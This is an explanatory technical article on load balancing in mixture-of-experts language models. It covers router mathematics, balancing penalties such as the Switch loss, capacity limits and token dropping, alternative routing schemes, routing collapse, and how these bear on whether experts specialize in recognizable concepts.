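# Load balancing and concept-aligned expert specialization in mixture-of-experts models

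## Experts, routers and concepts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers hold many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each piece of input. In a language model, that piece is a token, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Researchers have divided problems among specialized networks since the early 1990s. The sparse version now in use goes back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), in which Google researchers built layers of up to thousands of experts into language and translation models and ran a handful per example. Running so few experts lets a model have many parameters while limiting the computation for each token. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32.6 billion of them on any one token, according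 to Li's survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Each of its MoE layers holds 384 experts and runs 8 of them per token.

If each expert handled its own concept, such as chemistry or French verbs, as the word "expert" suggests, we could learn a good deal about how the model processed a sentence from which experts ran on it. But developers usually train these models with load balancing, which pushes all experts toward equal use, and concepts do not occur equally often in text.

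### One token through the layer

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. In each block, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token by itself. An ordinary ("dense") model has one feed-forward network per block, and every token passes through it. An MoE layer replaces this network with N feed-forward networks and a small router that chooses among them.

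The token reaches the layer as a vector x, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its context. The router is usually a single learned matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying it by x gives each expert a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The router then selects the k experts with the highest scores, a rule known as top-k routing. Only these run. Each one computes an output vector Eᵢ(x), and the layer multiplies each output by its weight gᵢ(x) and adds up the results:

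y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), where the sum runs over the k selected experts.

For example, in a layer with four experts and k = 2, a token with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 gets softmax weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Only the first two experts run, and the output is 0.64 times the first expert's vector plus 0.24 times the second's. Some models rescale the selected weights so that they add up to one (0.73 and 0.27 in this example), and some add a shared expert that runs on every token regardless of the router. Shazeer and colleagues also added random noise to the scores before the selection, partly to spread tokens across experts.

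*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts and k = 4. A token passes through about 3% of the experts in that layer, but it uses a larger share of the whole model because attention and several other parts run for every token.

An expert's score is a product of x with a fixed row of numbers, so tokens with similar vectors tend to go to the same experts. This is why experts can specialize. Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 7 in one layer has no particular relation to expert 7 in the next. A token trains only the experts that processed it.

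### Why developers even out the load

An expert's load is the fraction of routed tokens it receives, counting each token once for every expert it is sent to. The formula above does not keep loads equal, and developers have two reasons to balance them.

One reason to balance load is that every expert needs training signal. Shazeer and colleagues noticed that their router tended to settle on the same few experts for every input. Those experts trained faster, became more useful and so received still more tokens. If uncorrected, this can lead to routing collapse, where a few experts receive nearly all the tokens and the others stop learning.

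The other reason is hardware. Large models spread their experts over many processors (GPUs), and a layer cannot finish until the busiest GPU has finished. *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving* (2026) measured this imbalance in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 128 experts per layer. Without any balancing across devices at run time, the average GPU carried 42% of the busiest one's load when the experts were spread over 16 GPUs, and 24% with 64. On 64 GPUs, therefore, about three quarters of the GPU time set aside for the experts was spent waiting. Those figures come from running a finished model, but *TopoEP* (2026) describes the same delay in training, where devices that host popular experts finish late while the others wait. A few experts can be enough to cause it. In measurements from *ISER-MoE* (2026), the four busiest of 384 experts received 13% of a layer's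 assignments, compared with the 1% they would have received under equal use.

The two purposes of load balancing have different requirements, though engineers often treat them as a single problem. Learning requires that each expert receive enough tokens, not that all experts receive the same number. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model with 64 experts per layer and k = 8, trained on batches of roughly 4 million tokens. Under equal load, each expert would process about 500,000 tokens per batch. An expert with a tenth of that load would still receive 50,000, which is far from starvation, though whether it is enough to learn well is an empirical question.

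Hardware efficiency depends on the total load on each device, not on the load of any single expert. Li points out that engineers can even out the load across devices by copying a busy expert onto more devices or moving experts between them, without changing which experts a token uses. *ISER-MoE* uses copying. Copying adds communication time, and *TopoEP* found that 16% to 20% of the eight busiest experts in a layer changed from one small batch to the next, so relying on these methods instead of a balanced router has drawbacks. Neither purpose of balancing strictly requires every expert to have the same share, but equal shares satisfy both, and the usual balancing methods aim for them.

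### What it means for an expert to specialize

Interpretability researchers call a unit of a network monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. They first used these terms for single neurons. Polysemantic neurons are common in dense models, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions that interfere somewhat with each other. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) applies the terms to experts. It defines an expert's routing as monosemantic if a single concept or domain explains which tokens the expert gets, and polysemantic if the explanation requires several. A concept-aligned expert is a monosemantic expert whose tokens all share one concept that a person can recognize.

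An expert contains many neurons, so it can handle many concepts even if each neuron responds to only one. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons inside experts respond to single concepts more cleanly than neurons in dense models do, but this doesn't show that whole experts do the same. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They identified the neurons that contributed most to each of several kinds of text, such as code, medicine and mathematics. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15–24%. Yet the experts containing these neurons typically handled several kinds of text. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, study toy models and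 use "monosemantic" in a third sense, as shorthand for less superposition. They propose defining an expert's specialization by how cleanly it represents features rather than by its load.

Studies also disagree about the size of the thing an expert might specialize in. The smallest candidate is the token itself. Muennighoff and colleagues measured what fraction of a given token's occurrences went to a given expert. In one layer of OLMoE, a single expert was the router's first choice for every occurrence of "Sunday", "Christmas" and "rugby" in a sample of web text. Another took most occurrences of "brother", "daughter" and "father". (Whether Sundays and rugby make up one concept or two is the sort of thing on which two readers of the same list may differ.)

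A fine-grained concept is larger than a token and depends on context. Herbst and colleagues give the example of an expert that handles closing brackets in LaTeX but doesn't respond to all brackets or all LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues describe "micro-domains", such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures.

Broad domains, such as medicine, computer code and scientific papers, are larger still. To study them, researchers usually compare which experts run on different collections of text. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), for instance, the 64 experts most used for Wikipedia text and the 64 most used for code overlapped by only 16%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

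An expert can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an expert that processed all medical text and nothing else would look perfectly specialized in a study of domains, but a study of fine-grained concepts would show that it mixes anatomy, diseases and procedures. Some of the long-running dispute over whether experts specialize arises because studies use different tests.

An expert is concept-aligned only if a high share of the tokens it processes belongs to the concept. Muennighoff and colleagues measure domain specialization in the other direction, as the share of a domain's tokens that reach a given expert. They report that one expert in OLMoE's first layer received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. But arXiv supplied only 21 billion of the 4,060 billion training tokens, about 0.5%. With equal loads, each expert processes one token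 in eight, so even if this expert received every arXiv token, only about 4% of the tokens it processed in training would come from arXiv.

### How many experts are really in use

A layer may have 64 experts but send most of its load to ten of them. The effective number of experts measures this concentration as one divided by the sum of the squares of each expert's share of the load.

With four experts at 25% each, the squares of their shares add up to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and the effective number is 4. If one expert takes 70% and the other three take 10% each, the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the effective number drops to about 1.9. All four experts are still in use, but usage is about as concentrated as it would be with two equally used experts. Under top-k routing, the effective number cannot fall below k because the router sends each token to k different experts.

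Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, show that in an idealized case the standard balancing penalty equals the number of experts divided by this effective number. The penalty is 1 for the equal pattern above and about 2.1 for the unequal one, so reducing it pushes usage toward all of the layer's experts. They also trained small models on artificial data from a known number of sources, with more experts than sources. When training could set the experts' overall weights freely, usage settled on about as many experts as there were sources, and the rest could be pruned without losing accuracy. Balancing penalties spread usage out again. The experts were simple linear functions, far from a language model, but the right number of experts was known beforehand, which is rare.

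Figures for "effective experts" are not always comparable across papers. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a rise from 1.88 to 3.25 in a model with seven experts, but it computes the number from the router's weights for each input, then averages over inputs. A router that sent each input to one expert, but used four experts equally often overall, would score 1 by that method and 4 by the method described above.

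Neither version of the number measures what the experts do. Four experts that each took a random quarter of all tokens would score the maximum of 4 without matching any concept. Conversely, a text might contain only four concepts, one accounting for 70% of tokens and the others for 10% each. A router that sent each token to one expert and gave each concept its own expert would then produce the unequal pattern with an effective number of 1.9, and a balancing penalty would discourage it. To equalize the shares, the router would have to send some tokens of the common concept to experts that had been serving the rare ones.

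Real text is at least as lopsided. In OLMoE's training data, general web pages made up 95% of tokens, code 2.5%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together less than 0.1%, while an equal share for one of 64 experts is 1.6%. These are sources, not concepts, but they give an idea of the skew. Real text also contains far more fine-grained concepts than any layer has experts, as Lasy and colleagues point out, so some concepts would have to share an expert even without balancing. The remaining questions are how much balancing adds to this sharing and whether it changes which concepts end up together.

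In 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the balancing penalty in OLMoE because the model trained worse without it, but they disliked how it forced the model to use all experts about equally. "This could prevent the experts from specializing in certain data domains," they wrote, and they suggested this as a reason why earlier studies had found so little specialization. Their own model complicates that conjecture, since OLMoE trained with the penalty and still sent nearly all of arXiv to one expert. A domain that supplies half a percent of the data can go to a single expert without disturbing the balance much, provided that expert also processes enough other text to make up its share.

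## How balancing penalties and capacity limits move tokens between experts

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text. Developers can add a balancing penalty to this loss. The penalty rises as expert usage becomes less even, so training changes the router's scores partly to improve predictions and partly to even out usage. A capacity limit caps the number of tokens an expert can process in one batch, regardless of the router's scores.

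### Importance and load

Today's penalties descend from a pair that Shazeer and colleagues introduced in 2017. One of the pair evens out importance, which is the total weight that the router gives an expert over a batch of tokens:

Importanceᵢ = Σ gᵢ(x), where the sum runs over the tokens x in the batch

L_importance = w · CV(Importance)²

Here w sets the strength of the penalty, and CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the experts' importance values divided by their mean. If sᵢ is expert i's share of the total importance, then CV² = N · Σ sᵢ² − 1. This is the number of experts divided by the effective number, minus one, so it is zero when all experts have equal importance.

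Experts of equal importance can still have very different loads, since one may process a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added a load penalty, but they could not apply it to the raw token counts. Training adjusts each parameter according to the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in that parameter would change the loss. A tiny change in a router score usually doesn't change which experts are selected or how many tokens each receives, so a penalty on the raw counts would give the router no gradient.

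Their way around this used the random noise in their router. Instead of counting a token as 0 or 1 for an expert, they calculated the probability that the expert would make the top k if the router drew that expert's noise again:

P(x, i) = Φ((expert i's score without noise − the score it must beat) / noise scale)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the threshold is the kth highest score among the other experts. An expert with a score of 1.0, a threshold of 1.5 and a noise scale of 0.5 has a probability of Φ(−1), or about 0.16, of being selected. The token adds 0.16 to the expert's estimated load, and a slightly higher score would add slightly more. Each expert's Load is the sum of these probabilities over the batch, and the penalty is w · CV(Load)².

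The strength of the two penalties made little difference to prediction quality. When Shazeer and colleagues raised both penalty weights from 0.01 to 1 in a model with 256 experts, the busiest expert's load fell from 1.37 to 1.07 times the average, while perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, stayed at 35.7. But perplexity doesn't measure which tokens shared an expert, so these results don't settle whether stronger balancing changed what the experts specialized in.

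### The Switch loss

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, replaced the pair with a single penalty:

L_balance = α · N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

In this formula, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router assigns to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average softmax weight that expert i gets across all tokens in the batch, including tokens routed to other experts. Their models used k = 1. With a larger k, fᵢ is the expert's fraction of all assignments, which is its load.

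The gradient passes only through Pᵢ. The load fᵢ is a count, so training treats it as a constant that sets how strongly the penalty acts on each expert's weights. This makes the noise calculation unnecessary.

Multiplying by N makes the penalty equal α when all experts are used equally, however many there are. The penalty tracks the effective number of experts when the average weights match the loads (P = f), but the two can differ. Suppose a layer has two experts, with 60% of tokens going to expert 1 on weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and 40% going to expert 2 on weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Then f = (0.6, 0.4), P = (0.346, 0.654), and N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ is 0.94, slightly better than the score of 1 for perfect balance. The formula is therefore more useful for steering a router than for measuring imbalance.

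Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01, which evened out the load quickly without interfering with the main loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that a higher α can damage the main task when the balancing gradient conflicts with specialization. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the Switch loss as still dominant and lists OLMoE among the models that use it. The main alternative is loss-free balancing, which adjusts a bias on each expert's selection score instead of adding a penalty.

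### What the penalty does to one token

Take a token with router scores s₁ to s_N and softmax weights p₁ to p_N, in a batch of T tokens. Raising sᵢ slightly increases pᵢ at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It also reduces every other weight pⱼ, at a rate of pᵢpⱼ, because the weights must add up to one. To get the effect on the penalty, we multiply each of these changes by the load of the expert concerned, add them up, and divide by T because the token is only one of T in the average:

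∂L_balance/∂sᵢ = (αN/T) · pᵢ · (fᵢ − Σⱼ fⱼpⱼ)

The sum Σⱼ fⱼpⱼ is an average of the experts' loads, weighted by this token's router weights. Training moves scores against the gradient, so it lowers the scores of experts whose loads are above that average and raises the scores of those whose loads are below it.

For example, suppose four experts have loads of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and the token's weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The weighted average load is 0.385 + 0.025 + 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.43.

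| Expert | Load fᵢ | Token's weight pᵢ | fᵢ − 0.43 | pᵢ(fᵢ − 0.43) | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.084 | falls |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.18 | −0.018 | rises |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.1 | −0.28 | −0.028 | rises |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.38 | −0.038 | rises |

Expert 1 is by far the router's strongest match for this token, but the penalty lowers its score because so many other tokens go there too. Expert 2 has an equal share of the load, 0.25, but its score still rises because the formula compares that load with 0.43.

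The push is weaker when the router puts most of a token's weight on one expert. When the other experts split the remaining weight evenly, as they do here, the figure for expert 1 is p₁(1 − p₁) times the gap between its load and the others' average load, or 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.084. It is largest when p₁ is 0.5 and falls to about 0.004 when p₁ is 0.99. The penalty therefore acts mostly on borderline tokens, which gives some protection to a concept whose tokens nearly all have a high weight on one expert.

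The protection is only partial, because every token's score for expert 1 depends on the same row of the router matrix. When training changes that row to lower the score of a borderline token, it also lowers the score of every token with a similar vector, including tokens far from the border.

### What the penalty leaves out

The gradient formula contains loads and router weights but no measure of how well any expert would process the token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) build an argument on this in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. They call a balancing method "aggregate" if it depends only on the router's scores and the batch's routing statistics, and not on the experts' outputs or the prediction loss that another choice of experts would have produced. The Switch loss, the importance and load penalties, and loss-free balancing are all aggregate by this definition.

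If the router gives two tokens in the same batch weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for experts 1 to 4, the balancing penalty's gradient is the same for both, even if moving them would have different effects. Suppose expert 4 would process the first token as well as expert 1 does. Moving that token to expert 4 would then improve the balance without making the prediction worse, while moving the second token away from expert 1 could still ruin the prediction.

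The two tokens may still be routed differently, because the main loss also acts on the router. If expert 1 helps with a prediction, the main loss tends to raise its score, and this may outweigh the penalty. But Yoon and colleagues show that, for each expert that ran, the main loss's gradient depends on how that expert's output differs from the layer's combined output. The outputs of experts that did not run are not used. The router can therefore learn that expert 4 suits a token only after sending that token, or one like it, to expert 4. Balancing makes such trials more common, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't favor the useful ones.

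A defender of the penalty could argue that if it mostly moves borderline tokens, it should leave each expert with the tokens that suit it best. Chen and colleagues describe a closely related penalty as a price on each expert that rises when the expert is overused. Prices can ration a scarce good without anyone knowing who needs it most, because the buyers who need it least drop out. The argument holds only if the router's scores reflect how useful each expert is to each token.

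Yoon and colleagues tested how well routers choose experts, using correct solutions to hard mathematics problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B. At each token, they compared the eight experts the router chose in the last MoE layer with 32 other sets of eight, sampled from its 32 highest-scoring experts. On 79% of tokens, the model predicted the next token with high confidence whichever set it used, and the choice barely mattered. On the hardest 7%, the router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% expected from a random pick. Switching to the best set raised the probability of the correct next token from 40% to 61%. In three other models, including OLMoE, the gap between the router's set and the best set was 12 to 25 percentage points on the hardest tokens.

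Those gaps exaggerate what a better router could achieve, since the best of 33 options chosen with hindsight will usually beat even a sensible choice made in advance. Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem in a follow-up experiment by retraining only the last layer's router to favor sets of experts that had lowered the loss, leaving the experts unchanged. Both models they tried then did slightly better on competition mathematics. So the router's scores are an unreliable guide to which experts are useful for hard tokens, and the economic defense is weakest for those tokens. It is unclear how much of this is due to balancing, because the experiments did not compare models trained with and without it.

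### Capacity limits and dropped tokens

A penalty works gradually over many training steps and cannot guarantee that any particular batch is balanced. For example, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *CIPHER-MoE* that on text from a single specialist domain, 10% of the experts in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese model, handled more than 88% of the load. When they tried to fine-tune the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro without a limit on load, it ran out of memory before completing one step.

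Capacity limits prevent this by giving every expert a fixed number of slots per batch:

slots per expert = capacity factor × tokens × k / experts

With a capacity factor of 1, there are exactly as many slots as assignments, so some tokens miss out unless every expert receives an equal share. Developers usually set the factor somewhat higher to leave slack. When an expert receives more tokens than it has slots, the extra tokens skip it, which is known as token dropping. A dropped token still continues through the model because a transformer adds each layer's output to its input (the residual connection). With k = 1, the token gets no expert's contribution at that layer, but with a larger k it may still get contributions from its other experts.

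Suppose a layer has 64 experts, with k = 1 and a capacity factor of 1.25, and receives a batch of 4,096 tokens. Each expert has 1.25 × 4,096 / 64 = 80 slots. A concept that makes up 5% of the batch has about 205 tokens. If the router sends them all to one expert, about 125 overflow, even if that expert receives nothing else. The largest concept that fits in a single expert is about 2% of the batch.

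Making room for all 205 tokens would take a capacity factor of 3.2. Since the limit applies to every expert, the layer would reserve about 13,100 slots for 4,096 tokens and leave more than two thirds of those slots empty. Raising k to 8 also makes room, giving each expert 640 slots, but then seven other experts process each of the concept's tokens too.

The capacity limit changes which experts run, but it does not directly train the router. A dropped token provides no training signal from the main loss to the expert it missed, but it still counts toward that expert's fᵢ in the Switch loss, because Fedus and colleagues define fᵢ by the router's top choice, not by which tokens the expert processed. The penalty therefore keeps pushing the router away from a popular expert even when the capacity limit has already capped how many tokens that expert processes.

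Fedus and colleagues typically saw less than 1% of tokens dropped with their penalty in place. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, found that some experts exceeded their capacity by 20% to 40%, and they stress that penalties are least reliable early in training. The two findings are compatible because the first covers all tokens and the second covers the most overloaded experts.

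Even when the overall drop rate is low, one concept can lose most of its tokens. In the example above, the 125 dropped tokens are 3% of the batch but 61% of the concept's tokens.

Tighter capacity limits reduce average quality only slightly. When Fedus and colleagues cut the capacity factor from 1.25 to 1, log perplexity rose by 0.008 after 100,000 steps, and training ran about 10% faster.

A simple implementation fills the slots in the order the tokens arrive, so a token's position in the batch determines whether it gets a slot. Li, Meng and colleagues instead keep the tokens whose vectors are most similar to the expert's row in the router. While fine-tuning models with more than 250 billion parameters on specialist tasks, they also compared dropping the remaining tokens with rerouting them to another expert that had spare capacity and was a good enough match. Dropping produced better models,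 even though rerouting skips no computation. They attribute this to rerouted tokens changing the mix of text each expert trains on and interfering with what it has already learned. If that is right, dropping tokens can keep experts closer to a single concept than rerouting them does. These models use several experts per token, so a dropped token lost less than it would have with k = 1.

### Guaranteeing equal loads

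Some methods use no penalties and give every expert exactly the same number of tokens. Li, Meng and colleagues tried the crudest version, a fixed router that ignored the tokens' content and assigned them to experts in rotation by position. Fine-tuning steps on DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 27% less time than with ordinary routing, but the resulting model scored lower on all four tests of optimization problems, by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

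More useful methods treat routing as an optimization problem. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as choosing the assignments with the highest total router score, subject to each token getting a fixed number of experts and each expert getting an equal number of tokens. Solving this exactly is slow for large batches. Most models use top-k routing to fix the number of experts per token, and a penalty or a bias to approximately equalize the number of tokens per expert.

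*BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) assigns each token to one expert during training and gives every expert an equal quota of tokens. It uses an auction algorithm that raises the bids on contested tokens until every quota is filled. Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and four tokens whose scores for A and B are (5, 1), (4, 2), (3, 2.5) and (1, 4). Without a quota, the first three tokens would go to A. With a quota of two each, one of them must move to B, and moving the third reduces the total score least, by 0.5. As with a penalty, whether this is the right token to move depends on how well the scores measure each expert's suitability for a token.

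Equal assignment did not prevent recognizable specialization. Lewis and colleagues trained a layer of 128 experts this way and looked at which words most often preceded the positions each expert processed. For one expert, these words included "his", "its", "their" and "our". For another they included "said", "says" and "means", and for a third, "two", "50" and "80". They selected these examples and found many other experts harder to describe. The groups are also fairly superficial, as they note.

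The balanced assignment in BASE layers depends on every token in the batch, including later tokens in the same text, which a language model writing from left to right doesn't have yet. Lewis and colleagues therefore sent each token to its highest-scoring expert at test time. Tokens that the quota had moved to other experts during training could then go to the expert they matched best, which might have been trained less on such tokens.

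Expert-choice routing keeps the loads equal but lets the number of experts per token vary. In the version by Zhou, Lei and colleagues, each expert takes the n · c / N tokens with the highest scores for it, where n is the number of tokens in the batch, N is the number of experts and c is the average number of experts per token. A token may get several experts or none. With 4,096 tokens, 64 experts and c = 1, every expert takes exactly 64 tokens. If a concept has 205 tokens in the batch, its expert must leave 141 of them to other experts or to none. An expert for a concept with only 20 tokens must also take 44 other tokens.

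Expert choice did well on conventional measures. It reached the same perplexity as top-2 routing in less than half the training steps, and in the largest model tested it averaged 92.6 on 11 language tasks, against 90.3 for top-2. But like BASE layers, it has a problem when generating text, because its routing depends on later tokens that don't exist yet. Choosing the top tokens in a batch during training also lets information about later tokens leak into the processing of earlier ones.

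Sun and colleagues avoid this by giving each expert a score threshold, which they update during training so that the expert receives an equal share of tokens on average. A token goes to every expert whose threshold its score exceeds, regardless of the other tokens in the batch, so any single batch can still be uneven. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, this lowered the prediction loss by 0.067 compared with ordinary routing plus a balancing penalty.

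### Dropless training and current practice

Capacity limits were introduced partly because hardware and software needed to know the size of every computation in advance. *MegaBlocks* (2022) removed much of that need by breaking the experts' work into small blocks, so that a GPU can efficiently process a different number of tokens for each expert. Training without dropped tokens, known as dropless training, is the default in NVIDIA's widely used training library Megatron Core, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). The library offers capacity limits as an option, mainly to keep memory use predictable early in training, when the router is still poor. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) notes that many production models are dropless, although its own experiments drop tokens at a capacity factor of 1.25.

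Top-k routing, balanced by either a Switch-style penalty or a loss-free bias, remains the standard for language models that write from left to right. According to Li, BASE layers and expert choice have not replaced it because assigning a whole batch jointly is awkward when a model generates one token at a time. Expert choice has found a use in diffusion language models, as in *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), because these models refine a whole passage at once and so have all its tokens available.

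In a dropless layer, all 205 tokens of the common concept can go to one expert. That expert's load would then be 5%, more than three times the equal share of 1.6%. Only the penalty or the bias would counteract this imbalance, at the strength the developers chose.

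## What goes wrong when nothing keeps usage even

Without the penalty and the bias, the router tends to favor a few experts for reasons that have little to do with concepts. This is a problem even for a model with one expert per concept, where removing both could let each expert's load match how often its concept occurs.

### How a small lead grows

At the start of training, the experts' weights are random, so no expert is better than another at any kind of text. The router still has to pick k experts, and tiny differences in score decide which ones. Dhir, Cevher and Vankadara analyze this case mathematically for very wide networks in *Why Routers Freeze*. If every expert ran on every token and the router only weighted their outputs, the experts would stay statistically alike and never specialize. Top-k selection lets random differences separate the experts, which is useful, but it also makes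 the first division of tokens arbitrary.

Training then widens the gap, because an expert learns only from the tokens it processes. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, express this as

average gradient for expert i = pᵢ × (average gradient on the tokens that expert i processes)

where pᵢ is the probability that the router selects expert i. An expert with a pᵢ of 0.2 trains on about 200 of every 1,000 tokens, and one with a pᵢ of 0.002 trains on about two. The busier expert improves sooner. Its output then does more to reduce the prediction loss, so the main loss raises its score, and some borderline tokens switch to it. Those tokens train it further, and the loop can end in routing collapse.

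Learned routing can also make tokens harder to tell apart. *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2022) describes how it encourages token vectors to cluster around the experts' positions in the router.

### Two comparisons with and without a penalty

In 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues compared training with and without the Switch loss, a penalty they usually weight at 0.01. Without it, the router in the first MoE layer initially sent every token to the same expert. A second expert later received some tokens, but the rest remained dead experts, which receive almost no tokens and only take up memory. The imbalance peaked early, then eased slowly over the next few billion tokens. The run with the penalty had lower training and validation losses after only a few billion tokens. The training figures excluded the penalty, so the gap reflects better prediction.

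Shazeer and colleagues included a run without penalties in their 2017 comparison of penalty weights, with 256 experts and k = 4. The last column below converts their coefficient of variation (CV) for load into an effective number of experts, N / (1 + CV²).

| Importance weight | Load weight | Perplexity | CV of importance | CV of load | Busiest load ÷ average | Effective experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
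| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 3.04 | 3.01 | 17.80 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.47 | 249 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.15 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 255 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 1.37 | 253 |
| 1 | 1 | 35.7 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.07 | 256 |

Without either penalty, the busiest expert processed about 28% of all tokens, and perplexity was about 11% higher than in the other runs. Either penalty alone closed the gap.

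The table has no results between 25 and 249 effective experts. It shows that concentrating usage on a tenth of the experts makes predictions worse, but not that equal use is best. A model with 100 effective experts might have predicted just as well. The result for the weakest pair of penalties is slight evidence of this, since importance stayed noticeably uneven (about 208 effective experts by that measure) without raising perplexity. The OLMoE comparison has the same gap, because Muennighoff and colleagues tried only one penalty weight besides zero.

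Shazeer and colleagues also set all the router's parameters to zero before training, so that only random noise determined the first selections and loads began roughly equal. The model without penalties still became unbalanced, so starting with equal loads is not enough to prevent imbalance, although an uneven start may worsen it.

### Why similar tokens pile up on the same experts

*Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) examines load balance at random initialization, before any penalty has had an effect. A router with random rows spreads tokens fairly evenly if the token vectors point in many different directions, but if the vectors are nearly parallel, the same experts get the highest scores for almost every token.

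The reason is visible if we split an expert's score into two parts. Let c be the average of all the token vectors and wᵢ the router's row for expert i:

wᵢ · x = wᵢ · c + wᵢ · (x − c)

The first part is the same for every token, while the second varies from token to token. Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, with k = 1, and the second part gives A a lead over B of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 on four tokens. Two tokens then go to each expert. If the first part adds 2 to A's lead on every token, all four go to A, even though the tokens differ as much as before.

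Vectors in deep transformers tend to grow more alike from layer to layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that depth scaling, which multiplies each layer's contribution by 1/√L in a model with L layers, counters this and so improves balance at initialization.

A balancing penalty can deal with the same problem by changing the router. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves that, for a simplified penalty and small router scores, the router must give the shared part of the vectors almost the same score for every expert to minimize the penalty. The shared part then no longer affects which experts are selected. In the example, A's extra lead of 2 would disappear and the differences between tokens would remain.

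This is the most favorable account of what a penalty does, because the preference it removes carries no information about the token. But a real penalty acts on any unequal load, including load that is unequal because a concept is common. The proof rules out that case by assuming that whatever distinguishes the tokens is random and averages out to zero.

In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained with a balancing penalty, Wang and colleagues found a pattern that fits the proof. The token vectors became more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores did not. In Trinity Mini, trained with loss-free balancing and an optimizer called Muon, the vectors did not become more alike with depth, and there was no sign that the router suppressed a part shared across them. The models also differ in other ways, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered.

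### Can a better optimizer replace the penalty?

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. AdamW, long the standard choice, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update about equally strong in all of the matrix's main directions. With Muon, an expert's update is about the same size however many tokens the expert processed, which should weaken the feedback loop that favors heavily used experts.

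*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) tested this in small language models with 32 experts per layer and k = 4. The correlation between an expert's token count and the size of its update was 0.38 under AdamW and 0.02 under Muon, so Muon almost removed that link. Without any balancing, the layers ended with an average of 17.2 effective experts under Muon and 11.0 under AdamW. (Hernanz computes the effective number from entropy instead of squared shares, but it also reaches 32 when all experts have equal loads.) Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also saw more even usage with Muon over the first 1,000 steps of training a 500-million-parameter model.

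The first MoE layer did not follow this pattern. Hernanz found only 6.5 effective experts there under Muon, compared with 9.6 under AdamW. Early in Muon training, the layer's busiest expert processed 7.7 to 7.9 times as many tokens as it would have if usage were equal, and a ratio of 8 would mean it ran on every token.

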